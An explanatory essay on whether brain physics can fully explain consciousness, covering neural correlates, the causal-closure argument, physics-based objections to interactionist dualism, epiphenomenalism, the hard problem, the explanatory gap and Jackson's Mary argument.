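# Whether Brain Physics Can Fully Explain Consciousness

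## What it would mean for brain physics to explain consciousness

When a person looks at a ripe tomato, cells at the back of the eye turn light into electrical signals, and nerve cells in the brain fire in patterns that an electrode can record. The person also has the experience of seeing red. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this kind of experience phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. There is something it is like to see red, as there is to have a toothache or hear a clarinet.

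Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by the physical. In the tomato example, this means that the redness the person experiences depends only on what happens in their brain and body. Much of neuroscience assumes this. Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* that the first chapter of the field's standard textbook describes the mind as a set of operations that the brain carries out. Philosophers still dispute physicalism, partly because "the brain explains consciousness" can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

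The word "consciousness" also needs clarifying, because it can refer to a state or to its content. The state is whether someone is conscious at all. A person under deep anaesthesia normally has no experience, while a person who is awake or dreaming does. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) describes content as "what one is conscious of, when one is conscious", such as the tomato's redness or a tune running through someone's head. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2000) places background states between the two, such as being awake, dreaming or being under hypnosis. State and content may well have different mechanisms. When Chalmers was writing, researchers studying what makes a creature conscious at all tended to look in or around the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, while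 those studying visual content mostly looked at the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

### What counts as brain physics

The physics involved is ordinary. A neuron at rest pumps ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) across its membrane, which keeps the inside about 70 thousandths of a volt negative relative to the outside. When input from other cells pushes that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium flows in, and a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second runs down the cell's fibre. At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, the pulse releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and shift whole regions between sleepy and alert states. The combined currents of many thousands of cells also produce electric fields, which an electroencephalogram (EEG)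 detects at the scalp.

The account should also include the body. Blood brings the brain oxygen and glucose, hormones reach it from glands elsewhere, and the heart, gut and skin constantly send it signals. So what physicalists call the physical basis of experience can include the rest of the body, and it need not involve exotic particle physics.

### Three claims that often travel together

The weakest of the three claims is supervenience, which means that experience cannot differ unless the physical state differs. Similarly, two screens that match pixel for pixel show the same picture. If P is a person's complete physical state and E is their experience, then E = f(P) for some function f, so two people with the same P must have the same E. Many physical states can go with one experience, since the tomato might look exactly the same if one more or one fewer neuron fired.

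The strength of this claim depends on what "must" means. It can mean that the actual laws of nature tie experience to the physical. Chalmers accepts something like this but is not a physicalist. *A landscape of consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) classifies his "naturalistic dualism" as property dualism, the view that experience is a non-physical property of physical things such as brains. Physicalists need a stronger "must", on which a physical duplicate of a person without that person's experiences is impossible whatever the laws of nature are. The philosopher Frank Jackson, whom Kuhn quotes, describes physicalists as holding that any physical duplicate of him must feel pain when they stub their toe.

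Identity is the stronger claim that an experience *is* a physical process. A shadow changes only if the object, the light or the surface changes, but it is not the object. Lightning, by contrast, is an electrical discharge, so the discharge does not produce lightning as a second thing. Property dualists think experience is like the shadow, because it changes only if the brain changes but is something over and above the brain. They accept supervenience (in the version that rests on natural law) and reject identity.

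An identity claim can be about a particular experience or about a kind of experience. One can hold that this particular experience of red is this particular burst of neural activity without holding that seeing red in general is one kind of neural activity. Functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by what it does, usually accept the first claim and deny the second, since something with a different physical make-up might do the same thing.

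Explanation is the most ambitious of the three claims. It requires physics to make clear why the process is felt. The usual model for such an explanation is heat. Once someone understands how moving molecules make mercury expand and water boil, they can see why a gas with fast molecules has to be hot. But a full account of which neurons fire when someone sees red, and what their firing causes, seems to leave open why any of it comes with an experience. Chalmers calls this the hard problem.

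A person can reasonably believe that an experience is neural firing and still think that physics will never make this identity intelligible, for either of two reasons. The first is that identities do not need that sort of explanation. Nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, only how we know that he is. The second is that we may not know enough. In Kuhn's summary, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar supposes that some type of physical fact relevant to consciousness is still unknown to us, in which case our failure to see the connection is no evidence that it is missing.

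Many scientists seem to hold this combination of views. Navarro-Peña and colleagues surveyed 2,657 neuroscientists in 2025. About 64% agreed that all human mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 38% agreed that neuroscience can explain, or ever will explain, the existence of subjective experience. These figures are uncertain because only 1.39% of those invited replied, and respondents could agree with several positions at once. For example, 43% also agreed that mental activity is *not* entirely reducible to the nervous system, so at least about one respondent in twenty must have endorsed both a statement and its denial.

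Francken and colleagues found a similar apparent conflict among specialists. Of 166 consciousness researchers who attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019, 67.3% thought a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness possible, and 67.5% thought that an account of all the functional and behavioural properties would still leave something out. At least about a third must have held both views. The two views can be consistent, since one could think that biology contains more than functions. Francken and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have read the question about functions in different ways.

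Laboratory research can make much progress by assuming only supervenience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging whether artificial systems are conscious, separates the hard problem from the mapping problem of determining which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. Researchers can study the mapping problem by assuming only that a mapping exists and that people can discover it, so dualists and physicalists can use the same data.

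### From correlation to cause to identity

The first step towards any of these claims is to find which brain activity tracks experience rather than the light entering the eye. Binocular rivalry helps because experience changes while the input stays the same. If an experimenter shows horizontal stripes to one eye and vertical stripes to the other, the viewer mostly sees one set, then the other, in alternation. Chalmers describes how Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press a bar to indicate which image they saw, while recording from single neurons. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, many cells tuned to vertical lines kept firing when the monkey signalled that it saw horizontal ones. In the inferior temporal cortex, a much later stage, almost all the relevant horizontal cells and almost none of the vertical ones fired at those times, and the pattern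 reversed when the monkey's answer did.

That is a good correlation, but the inferior temporal activity could still be something that merely precedes the experience, such as a shift of attention, or follows it, such as preparing to press the bar. To show that the activity causes the experience, a researcher has to intervene. If certain cells produce the experience of a face, stimulating them should make a person see a face where there is none, and silencing them should stop the person from seeing one that is there.

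If such experiments all succeed, they establish that changing the cells changes the experience, which a dualist can accept. Neural activity and experience would always occur together whether the activity produces the experience by a law of nature or is the experience, so no intervention on the cells can distinguish these hypotheses. The experiments could still refute identity, and supervenience along with it, by producing a single clear case of the same total brain activity with a different experience.

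The step from cause to identity therefore rests on argument. One argument is that a single event is a simpler hypothesis than two events plus a special law to connect them. Physicalists also argue from causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, which seems to leave a separate experience no causal role. Chalmers's foundational questions for the field include, as separate questions, how to find the neural correlate of consciousness, what the correlate will explain, and whether consciousness reduces to it.

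### The neural correlate of consciousness

Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who launched the modern search for the neural correlates of consciousness around 1990, used the word "correlate" because they wanted to take no side between dualism and physicalism. Koch later explained this in a passage reproduced by Closer To Truth, a broadcaster and website on science and philosophy.

A neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the smallest set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a given experience. "Jointly sufficient" means that the experience occurs when all the members of the set are active in the right way, even if no single member is enough by itself. The definition specifies the smallest set because the whole brain is also sufficient for seeing red, and would otherwise count as an NCC. Researchers therefore try to exclude whatever can be removed without losing the experience, which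 turns out to be quite a lot. For example, the cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, but damage to it has little effect on consciousness.

The definition does not say that the set is necessary, so a different set of neurons might also be enough for the same experience of red. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (2016) traces this usual reading, minimally sufficient but not necessary, to Chalmers. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* notes that "sufficient" also has more than one meaning. As with supervenience, the mechanisms may be sufficient given the laws of nature or sufficient without any law, and an experiment shows at most the first.

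A correlate of consciousness also has to match what a person experiences. The brain processes a great deal of information without the person being aware of it. Chalmers discusses a patient, D.F., who could not consciously identify the orientation of a slot but could easily post an envelope through it. Some part of her visual system carried accurate information about the angle and guided her hand, but it was not a correlate of seeing the angle, because she had no such experience.

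If blood stops flowing to the brain, a person loses consciousness within seconds, so blood flow is necessary for consciousness, though perhaps no particular patch of cortex is. But the supply of oxygen and glucose does not determine whether the person sees red or green, so neuroscientists count it as a background condition, or enabling factor, outside the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC). Most treat the brainstem's arousal systems, which keep the cortex excitable, in the same way.

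This line is not always easy to draw, because "minimal" means minimal with certain conditions held fixed, and somebody has to choose the conditions. Someone who thinks the structures beneath the cortex generate experience themselves would count the arousal systems as part of the correlate. That view has a fair amount of support, at least about babies. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, asked 247 people connected with two consciousness conferences for the main neural basis of infant consciousness, with several answers allowed. Sensory cortex got 42%, subcortical systems 28% and frontal cortex 22%, and 42% chose the agnostic option.

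### The main positions, and who holds them

*Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Most are variations on the much shorter list below, and the first four on that list are usually physicalist.

- Identity theory: each kind of experience is a kind of brain process.
- Functionalism: what a mental state does makes it the state it is, whatever the material.
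- Biological naturalism: consciousness depends on specifically biological properties.
- Illusionism: phenomenal consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, is an illusion that the brain produces.
- Property dualism: experience is a non-physical property of physical things such as brains.
- Substance dualism: the mind is a separate thing that interacts with the body.
- Panpsychism: experience, or something like it, is a basic feature of matter.
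- Dual-aspect monism: the mental and the physical are two aspects of one underlying reality.
- Idealism: mind is fundamental and the physical world depends on it.

Physicalism is the leading view among philosophers, but the question remains contested. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 academic philosophers, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1% towards non-physicalism. On consciousness, 33% favoured functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% identity theory and 7.5% panpsychism. Since 62% said that there is a hard problem, a fair number of physicalists probably think so too. The most recent figures for people in consciousness research come from Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, who asked 247 respondents which theories they found most promising. The global neuronal workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain, got 39%, biological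 theories 33%, panpsychist theories 15%, illusionist theories 14%, and dualist and idealist theories 7% each. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and finding a theory promising is much weaker than believing it.

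## The argument from physics

Experiences seem to make things happen. A thirsty person gets a drink, and someone with toothache phones the dentist. The philosopher David Papineau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), writes that the driving motive for physicalism is the need to explain how mental events can have physical effects like these. The argument he describes goes roughly as follows:

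1. Experiences cause bodily movements.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (This is causal closure.)
3. Bodily movements do not routinely have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So the experiences that cause bodily movements are physical.

A person holding a hand in a bucket of ice water feels a growing ache and, after forty seconds, pulls the hand out because it hurts. Physiologists can describe this movement without mentioning the ache. Cold excites nerve endings in the skin, signals travel up the spinal cord, and activity spreads through the brain until cells in the motor cortex fire. Signals from those cells travel back down the cord, calcium floods the muscle fibres, and the arm bends. If closure is true, physical events of this kind are enough to bend the arm.

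Nearly everyone assumes that the ache also caused the arm to move. If the ache were separate from the brain activity, the movement would have had two sufficient causes, like the death of a man shot by two assassins at the same instant. That can happen once by coincidence, but here it would have to happen every time anyone acted because of how they felt. The physicalist concludes that the ache was the brain activity, or at least nothing over and above it.

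The argument applies only to experiences that have physical effects. These include any experience that a person can describe, because the experience causes their mouth to move when they describe it.

### How closure became the standard view

Closure is the least obvious premise, and for much of the history of physics it was not the accepted view. Descartes thought that the total quantity of motion in the world stays the same, but he counted speed and ignored direction, so an immaterial mind could steer particles in the brain without breaking his law. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* recounts that Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of kinetic energy and of momentum, which includes direction. This ruled out such steering. Newton's physics came next in Papineau's history, and it was more permissive because it allowed forces of any kind. Early Newtonians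 counted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism, and saw no conflict with physics.

In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists accepted that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. This principle still allowed for mental forces that stored energy and gave it back, as a spring does. Many people at the time thought that this happened, and the phrase "nervous energy" survives from then. But the principle excluded mental forces that arose spontaneously and followed no law, since nothing would stop them from creating energy.

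On Papineau's account, the decisive change came from twentieth-century physiology. Detailed research on living tissue, especially nerve cells, found no effect that needed a force unknown outside living bodies. One example is the sodium channel, the pore whose opening starts a nerve impulse. In 1952, before anyone had done molecular work on the channels, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, reasoned from physical principles that a change in voltage must push charged particles outward through the membrane, and that this movement opens the channel. *Voltage gated sodium and calcium channels*, a review, describes how Armstrong and Bezanilla later detected the tiny currents that such a movement should produce.

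By the middle of the twentieth century only a minority of scientists still believed in special mental or vital forces, and philosophers began publishing arguments for physicalism soon afterwards. Papineau takes this timing as evidence that physicalism follows the science and is more than a philosophical fashion. The evidence against such forces is limited, though, because nobody has tracked every ion in a living human brain during a decision. Experiments on isolated squid nerve fibres don't settle the matter, since a dualist has no reason to expect a soul to act there.

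### Carroll's argument from known physics

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll approaches the gap by starting instead with the brain's particles, which are electrons, protons and neutrons. A single theory, the Core Theory, covers these particles and the forces between them, including gravity where it is weak. Physicists have confirmed it in collisions where particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt). The electrochemistry of a living body involves less than 10² electronvolts per reaction. For the theory to fail in the brain because of the energies involved, physicists would have to be wrong about its energy range by a factor of more than a billion.

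An undiscovered force strong enough to push ions around in a neuron would interact with ordinary matter strongly enough for experiments to have found it. Carroll also considers whether electrons could have hidden mental states, so that one electron could be happy and another sad. In quantum theory, extra states change how often particles scatter off one another, and the measured rates fit an electron with two spin states and no others.

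Carroll argues that the Core Theory applies to the brain even though a brain has about 10²⁷ particles and a collider experiment involves only a few. He says the theory's limits concern energy and gravity, and that the same equations govern an electron in a rock and an electron in a brain. A brain is also nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. It has less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics. He concedes that present data do not exclude new laws that take effect only in very complex arrangements of matter, but such laws would overturn locality, the principle that a field responds only to what is happening at the same point.

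Nobody has solved the Core Theory's equations for a whole brain, so the argument relies on a very well tested theory, good reasons to think it applies to brains, and the lack of any known exception. This seems to me about as good as evidence for a universal claim gets without checking every case.

### How hard would a mind have to push?

The sodium channel also gives a sense of scale. The review *Voltage-sensing domains* gives 12 elementary charges as the amount that has to move through the membrane's electric field to open one type of sodium channel. Other estimates run up to 16. Hodgkin and Huxley's own figure was 6, though they stressed that it was a minimum, as *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* explains. The energy is the charge times the voltage. For a change of about 50 millivolts, that is

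12 × (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) × (0.05 volts) ≈ 10⁻¹⁹ joules,

or 0.6 electronvolts. The brain uses about 20 joules every second, so nobody could find a missing or extra 10⁻¹⁹ joules by checking its energy budget.

A mind would need even less than that. Heat makes channels open and close at random, and in a simple model with one open and one closed state, an influence of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules would double the odds that a channel is open. When a cell is close to its firing threshold, a few extra open channels could sometimes determine whether it fires.

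On the scale of atoms, however, this effect is large. Three thousandths of a billionth of a billionth of a joule is about a fiftieth of an electronvolt, and physicists measure hydrogen's energy levels to much better than a billionth of an electronvolt. Carroll discusses the possibility that mental features of a situation alter particles' masses or charges. In the simple model, the channel's charges would have to change by about 3% to double the odds, but no experiment has ever found any variation in the electron's charge. So the influence would have to occur in brains but nowhere physicists have looked.

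### Whether quantum chance leaves room

Quantum theory might seem to leave more room for the mind to act on the brain, since it gives only probabilities for many events. Friedrich Beck and John Eccles proposed in 1992 that the mind acts at synapses, where a nerve impulse only sometimes triggers the release of a packet of transmitter. In a passage reproduced in Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse*, they hypothesise that an intention briefly raises the probability of release in selected parts of the cortex.

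The neuroscientist Peter Clarke, in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014), objects that the energy changes involved would be too small. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how large an energy change can stay hidden for a given time, and for 10 microseconds the limit is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ joules. Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?* quotes Clarke's calculation that this is about 200,000 times too small to disrupt even the weakest kind of chemical bond. (The quotation has 10 milliseconds, but the energy fits microseconds.) The thermal energy of the surrounding molecules is about a billion times larger than the limit, and neurons have to work reliably despite it. Chaotic amplification would not solve the problem, because it would presumably amplify the thermal energy as well. Clarke allows that other kinds of quantum indeterminism can be much larger,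 but says nobody has shown that they play a role in the brain.

Beck and Eccles's proposal would have a problem even if the sizes were right. Suppose that quantum theory, given the exact physical state of a synapse, predicts a 30% chance of release, and that the person's intention raises the chance to 50%. In a thousand physically identical cases there would be about 500 releases instead of the roughly 300 that quantum theory predicts, so quantum theory would be wrong about synapses.

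The Born rule gives the probability of a quantum outcome a as p(a) = |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is the amplitude, a number that the theory assigns to that outcome. Carroll writes the alternative as p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), where Mₐ is some mental feature of the situation. This changes the law, and anyone who proposes it should be able to specify f and say how M behaves. In *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws*, Mohrhoff (1997) accepts that interactionism, the view that a non-physical mind acts on the body, implies departures from physical law. He suggests that the conscious self modifies the electromagnetic interactions between particles.

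Because of quantum chance, closure needs careful wording. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several versions, including one of Papineau's on which physical causes suffice to fix the *chances* of their effects. This is enough for the causal argument. A mind that left all the chances exactly as they were would respect it, but it is hard to see how such a mind could make the hand more likely to come out of the water. (Some theories tie consciousness itself to quantum processes in the brain, which is a separate matter that a later section covers.)

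### Why energy conservation does not refute dualism

A quicker objection to interactionism is that a non-physical mind would have to add energy to the brain, and energy cannot be created. Summhammer (2024) argues that in classical physics, a non-material mind could not interfere without violating the conservation of momentum, energy or angular momentum. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, Cucu and Pitts (2019) agree that a mind acting on the brain would violate conservation, but ask why this should count against the dualist.

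Their reasoning rests on a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. If the laws governing a system are the same at all times, the system's energy is conserved, and the converse also holds. A block on a spring shows how this works. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where m is the block's mass, v its speed, x the distance by which the spring is stretched and k the spring's stiffness. If k is constant, so is E. If something stiffens the spring while it is stretched, E changes at the rate ½x² × dk/dt. Nobody regards this as a crisis for physics, since something is acting on the spring from outside.

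Cucu and Pitts do the corresponding calculation for a field φ, which is closer to what fundamental physics describes. If k varies, energy appears at each point at the rate ½φ² × ∂k/∂t. Wherever k is constant in time, energy is conserved as usual. So if minds act on brains, energy conservation fails in brains but still holds in refrigerators. Anyone who insists that it must hold in brains too is assuming that nothing non-physical acts there, which the interactionist denies.

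The same calculation undermines some attempts to reconcile dualism with energy conservation. The philosopher E. J. Lowe suggested that a mind might act by altering physical constants, such as the electron's charge, without creating any energy. But energy conservation fails when such constants vary over time. Other dualists have suggested that the mind only moves energy from one place to another. But modern conservation laws are local, which means that the energy in a region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary. Energy that vanished in one place and appeared in another without flowing between them would violate the law in both places.

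Dimitrijević (2019) argues that the case for closure works only against mental forces that cause accelerations. He thinks that mental causation could instead redistribute energy, and that physics is therefore neutral between physicalism and dualism. If Cucu and Pitts are right about locality, redistribution will not keep dualism consistent with the conservation laws. Gibb, in *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum*, argues more cautiously that the conservation laws imply closure only with further assumptions about how something non-physical could affect a physical system.

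*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* discusses whether physics deductively entails causal closure, as arguments from conservation laws suppose. That deduction seems to fail, for the reason Cucu and Pitts give. The inductive case is much better. Nobody has needed a special force to explain the physiological record, and Carroll points out that the relevant physics has passed every test in the relevant range. Cucu and Pitts themselves say that the proper way to test interactionism is to study the brain, and Cucu suspects that the neuroscience of voluntary action contains a conspicuous gap in the chain of physical causes. But researchers may simply not have traced all the causes, and an interactionist who relies on such a gap should be able to say which particles depart from the known laws, and by how much.

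Closure is therefore an empirical claim, and someone with a very strong independent reason to think that experience is non-physical could reasonably doubt it. The argument from physics depends heavily on whether there is such a reason.

### If experience causes nothing

A dualist can accept closure and give up the claim that experiences cause movements. This view, called epiphenomenalism, holds that brain processes cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. Papineau cites Frank Jackson's papers of the 1980s and Chalmers's 1996 book for this view. If it is right, the ache from the ice water is real, but the person would have pulled their hand out at the same moment without it.

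One problem with the view that experience has causes but no effects is that nature offers no other example of such a thing. The problem it raises for people's own reports is probably more serious. On this view, when a person says "that hurt", the pain did not cause the words. Carroll compares such a person to someone carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff" who can never look inside, because anything they learned from looking would change their behaviour. If the laws of physics produce our behaviour without help from experience, people would say that they have experiences whether or not they had any. Introspection would then be an unreliable guide, yet it was the main reason for thinking that experience is non-physical.

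Epiphenomenalists reply that brain activity could cause both the ache and the words, just as low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. The barometer is a good guide to storms even though neither causes the other. This explains how the words could be reliable, but not how anyone could find out that they are, because the reasoning that leads a person to epiphenomenalism is also brain activity and would have gone the same way without the ache. Some epiphenomenalists answer that people know their pains by having them, with no need for a causal link. I find it hard to see how such knowledge could affect what a person thinks or writes about pain.

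### Two causes for every action, and Kim's exclusion argument

The other option is to accept that actions have two causes. Papineau cites Mellor and Kroedel as philosophers who think that experiences and brain activity are distinct and both cause the arm to bend. The comparison with the assassins is not quite fair, because if a law of nature ties the ache to the brain activity, the two causes always occur together and there is no coincidence to explain. But the ache is then redundant, since the brain activity would have bent the arm anyway, and no other part of nature is known to work like this.

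The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument uses similar reasoning against physicalists who hold, as functionalists usually do, that pain depends on neural activity but is a different property from it. The neural activity is already sufficient to make the arm bend. If being in pain is a different property, then either the movement has two sufficient causes or the pain as such does not cause it. So these physicalists have to identify pain with a neural property or admit that they have the epiphenomenalist's problem too.

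They usually reply that the two causes are not independent. Nobody treats a tomato's being scarlet and its being red as competing causes when it attracts a bird, because being scarlet is all it takes to be red. If, likewise, the neural activity is all it takes for the pain to occur, the pain is not an additional cause. Papineau calls this "weak" overdetermination. Property dualists cannot use this reply, because they think the pain also requires a law of nature connecting it to the brain.

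Some physicalists go further and say that the mental property can be the better candidate for the cause. If a pigeon pecks at tiles of any shade of red, it is misleading to say that a tile's being crimson caused the peck, because the pigeon would have pecked a scarlet tile too. Similarly, if the hand would have come out of the water whichever neurons had realised the pain, perhaps the pain is the cause. But then the movement has a mental cause instead of a physical one, and closure, on which the argument depends, looks false. Papineau suggests restating closure as the claim that earlier physical events fix all physical effects, or their chances, by law, whatever we call the cause. This version still excludes an independent mind. I think the reply to Kim succeeds if the neural activity guarantees the pain, but the original dispute is about whether it does.

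Russellian monism also avoids the problem, though it is not straightforwardly physicalist. Russellian monists point out that physics describes what mass and charge do, and suppose that experience, or something like it, belongs to the underlying nature of whatever does it. An ache is then part of what the brain activity is, so the two do not compete as causes, and physics remains causally closed. Carroll objects that such mental aspects make no difference to any prediction. He is right, but Russellian monists offer their view as an account of what physical things are, and do not expect it to predict behaviour any differently.

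### Identity theory, past reductions and simplicity

Identity theorists accept the conclusion of the causal argument literally. U. T. Place asked in a 1956 paper whether consciousness is a brain process, and J. J. C. Smart argued in 1959 that sensations are brain processes. They thought science could discover this, as it had discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge, so the claim doesn't require the word "pain" to mean anything about neurons. Smart objected that if sensations were not brain processes, they would be "nomological danglers", connected to the brain by laws of nature but contributing nothing to the explanation of behaviour.

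David Lewis and David Armstrong argued differently for the identity of mental states with physical states. They held that we pick out pain by its causal role, as the state that injury tends to produce and that tends to produce wincing and withdrawal. If physiologists find that a certain neural state plays this role, then that state is pain. Papineau notes that all these arguments tacitly assume the causal closure of physics, since without it something non-physical might play part of the causal role.

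Physicalists also appeal to science's past successes. *Can Science Explain Consciousness?*, an essay in defence of physicalism, lists heat, lightning and genetics as examples, but gives most weight to the explanation of life. Nineteenth-century biologists posited a vital force to explain the difference between living and non-living matter. Wöhler's synthesis of urea from inorganic chemicals in 1828, and later the discovery of metabolic pathways and the molecular basis of heredity, gradually removed the need for one.

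Science's record of explaining things like life and heat is a decent reason to expect more progress, but it is weaker evidence that physics can explain experience than it seems. Biologists had to explain what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and once they had, there was little left for a vital force to account for. If the hard problem is real, explaining everything the brain does would still leave experience unexplained. Heat raises a similar difficulty, because physicists explained its effects on mercury and water but not the feeling of warmth.

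The other supporting argument, simplicity, cannot replace closure. In the 2015 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Papineau argues that simplicity favours physicalism over epiphenomenalism, with its peculiar one-way causes, but not over interactionism. A world in which minds and brains act on each other is not especially complicated, and for a long time this was the default view. He makes a similar point about the argument that identity best explains the correlations between experiences and brain states. An interactionist would have no reason to expect a pain to come with a matching brain state at the same moment, since the pain could act by itself. So in his view, anyone who starts from such correlations has already set interactionism aside.

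Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory over another only when both account for the same facts. Someone who thinks the physical description leaves out how pain feels will regard physicalism as incomplete, so its simplicity will not persuade them.

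## The argument that physical facts leave experience out

The causal argument gives physicalists a good reason to think that an ache is a brain process. Their opponents answer that a complete physical description of someone with an ache would leave out how it feels, so the ache must be more than a brain process.

### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separates the hard problem from several easy ones. The easy problems include how the brain tells stimuli apart, how people report their mental states and how waking differs from sleep. He calls them easy only because researchers know what a solution would look like, and he expects solving them to take a century or two. Each concerns something the brain does, and finding the mechanism that does it is enough to explain it.

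Suppose biologists have explained how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who complains that they have not explained why DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene", which means whatever does that job. But someone who asks why the brain's processing of red light comes with an experience of red does not seem to have misunderstood anything.

Chalmers discusses Crick and Koch's 1990 theory that oscillations in the cortex at 35 to 75 cycles per second are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might join an object's colour to its shape and hold both in working memory. But even if they accompany every experience, the theory does not explain why joining and storing information should feel like anything. Chalmers thinks the difficulty is general, because physics describes how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes, and such a description implies only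 further facts about arrangement and change.

The philosopher Joseph Levine had made a similar point twelve years earlier, in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). Philosophers often used "the firing of C-fibres" (a type of nerve fibre) as a stand-in for whatever physical process pain might be. Levine compared the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres with the claim that heat is the motion of molecules. The motion of molecules explains everything that heat does, and the firing of C-fibres may likewise explain why a person pulls away from a pin. But nothing about the firing makes it fit the feeling of pain better than some other feeling. Levine called this an explanatory gap. He also found it just as easy to imagine the brain process behind seeing a cucumber's green going with the experience of red as with the experience of green.

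One objection is that physics has unexplained facts too. No deeper law explains the strength of gravity, and this bothers few people. Levine answers that such facts belong at the most basic level of nature, but consciousness seems to occur only in large, highly organised systems, where a materialist expects to explain everything in terms of its parts.

Levine thought the gap might be only in our understanding, so he did not conclude that materialism is false. But he also thought the gap would stop us from finding out which physical state pain is. Suppose we met aliens who behaved just as we do when injured, but whose nervous systems were hydraulic, with valves opening where our fibres fire. They feel no pain if pain is the firing of fibres, but they do if pain is either fibres firing or valves opening. Levine could not see what evidence would decide between these hypotheses. According to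 Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work has moved towards strong emergentism, the view that complex systems have basic new properties that nobody could derive from their parts.

Many identity theorists reply that identities need no explanation, just as nothing needs to explain why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, objects that someone with a complete physical description of the world could work out that water is H₂O, because the description would show what fills the lakes and how it behaves. No such reasoning seems to lead from neurons to pain. The identity of pain with a brain process would therefore be a basic principle, a status that elsewhere only the fundamental laws of nature have. A physicalist can consistently accept this, but can no longer say that the identity of pain with a brain process is just like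 that of water with H₂O.

### Mary and the colour red

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, tried to turn this sense that something is missing into an argument. He first imagined Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes that look alike to everyone else into two groups, and makes the same groups again after someone shuffles them. Fred sees two colours where others see one. Jackson thought scientists could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like.

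His better-known example is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns from a black-and-white television everything physical about what happens when people see colours. Then someone lets her out, and she sees something red. The argument is:

1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. On her release, she learns a fact about seeing red, namely what it is like.
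3. So some facts about seeing red are not physical facts.

The physical facts in this argument include the causes and effects of every brain state, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains. If the argument works, it therefore refutes functionalism as well as identity theory. Jackson also distinguished it from Thomas Nagel's argument that humans cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat. Physicalism does not imply that humans can imagine every experience, so a failure to imagine one does not count against it. In Jackson's argument, Mary is supposed to lack information.

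The philosopher David Lewis denied that Mary lacks any facts. His *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lewis agreed that no amount of physics teaches a person what it tastes like. But he thought that people who try it gain abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it, and predicting whether they would want more Vegemite ice cream. He compared the case to a machine that stores facts and also recognises patterns by making a template of each one it meets. Even with a full description of a new pattern, the machine could not recognise it, because it would have no template. Lewis thought the machine lacks an ability, and Mary may be like the machine.

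But knowing what an experience is like does not always bring these abilities. Someone looking at a paint sample knows what that exact shade is like, even if a minute later they cannot picture it or tell it from similar shades. *Why the ability hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that Mary gains the abilities because she has found out what red is like. If so, the ability reply leaves open whether what she found out was a fact.

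Other physicalists think that Mary does gain knowledge, but of a fact she already knew. A woman may know that her train leaves at noon, then look at the station clock and realise that it leaves now. This makes her run, but it is the same departure she already knew about. Similarly, Mary already knew that people looking at tomatoes are in a certain brain state. When she is in that state herself, she can think of it in a new way, as *this* state.

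The difficulty is that when people have two ways of thinking about one thing, each way usually relies on a different property. For example, they can think of water as the clear liquid in lakes or as H₂O, a kind of molecule. If Mary now thinks of the brain state by how it feels, its feel looks like a further property missing from her physics. In 1959 Smart credited an early version of this objection to the philosopher Max Black. Physicalists answer that concepts of experience work differently, and this proposal also bears on Kripke's argument and the zombie argument.

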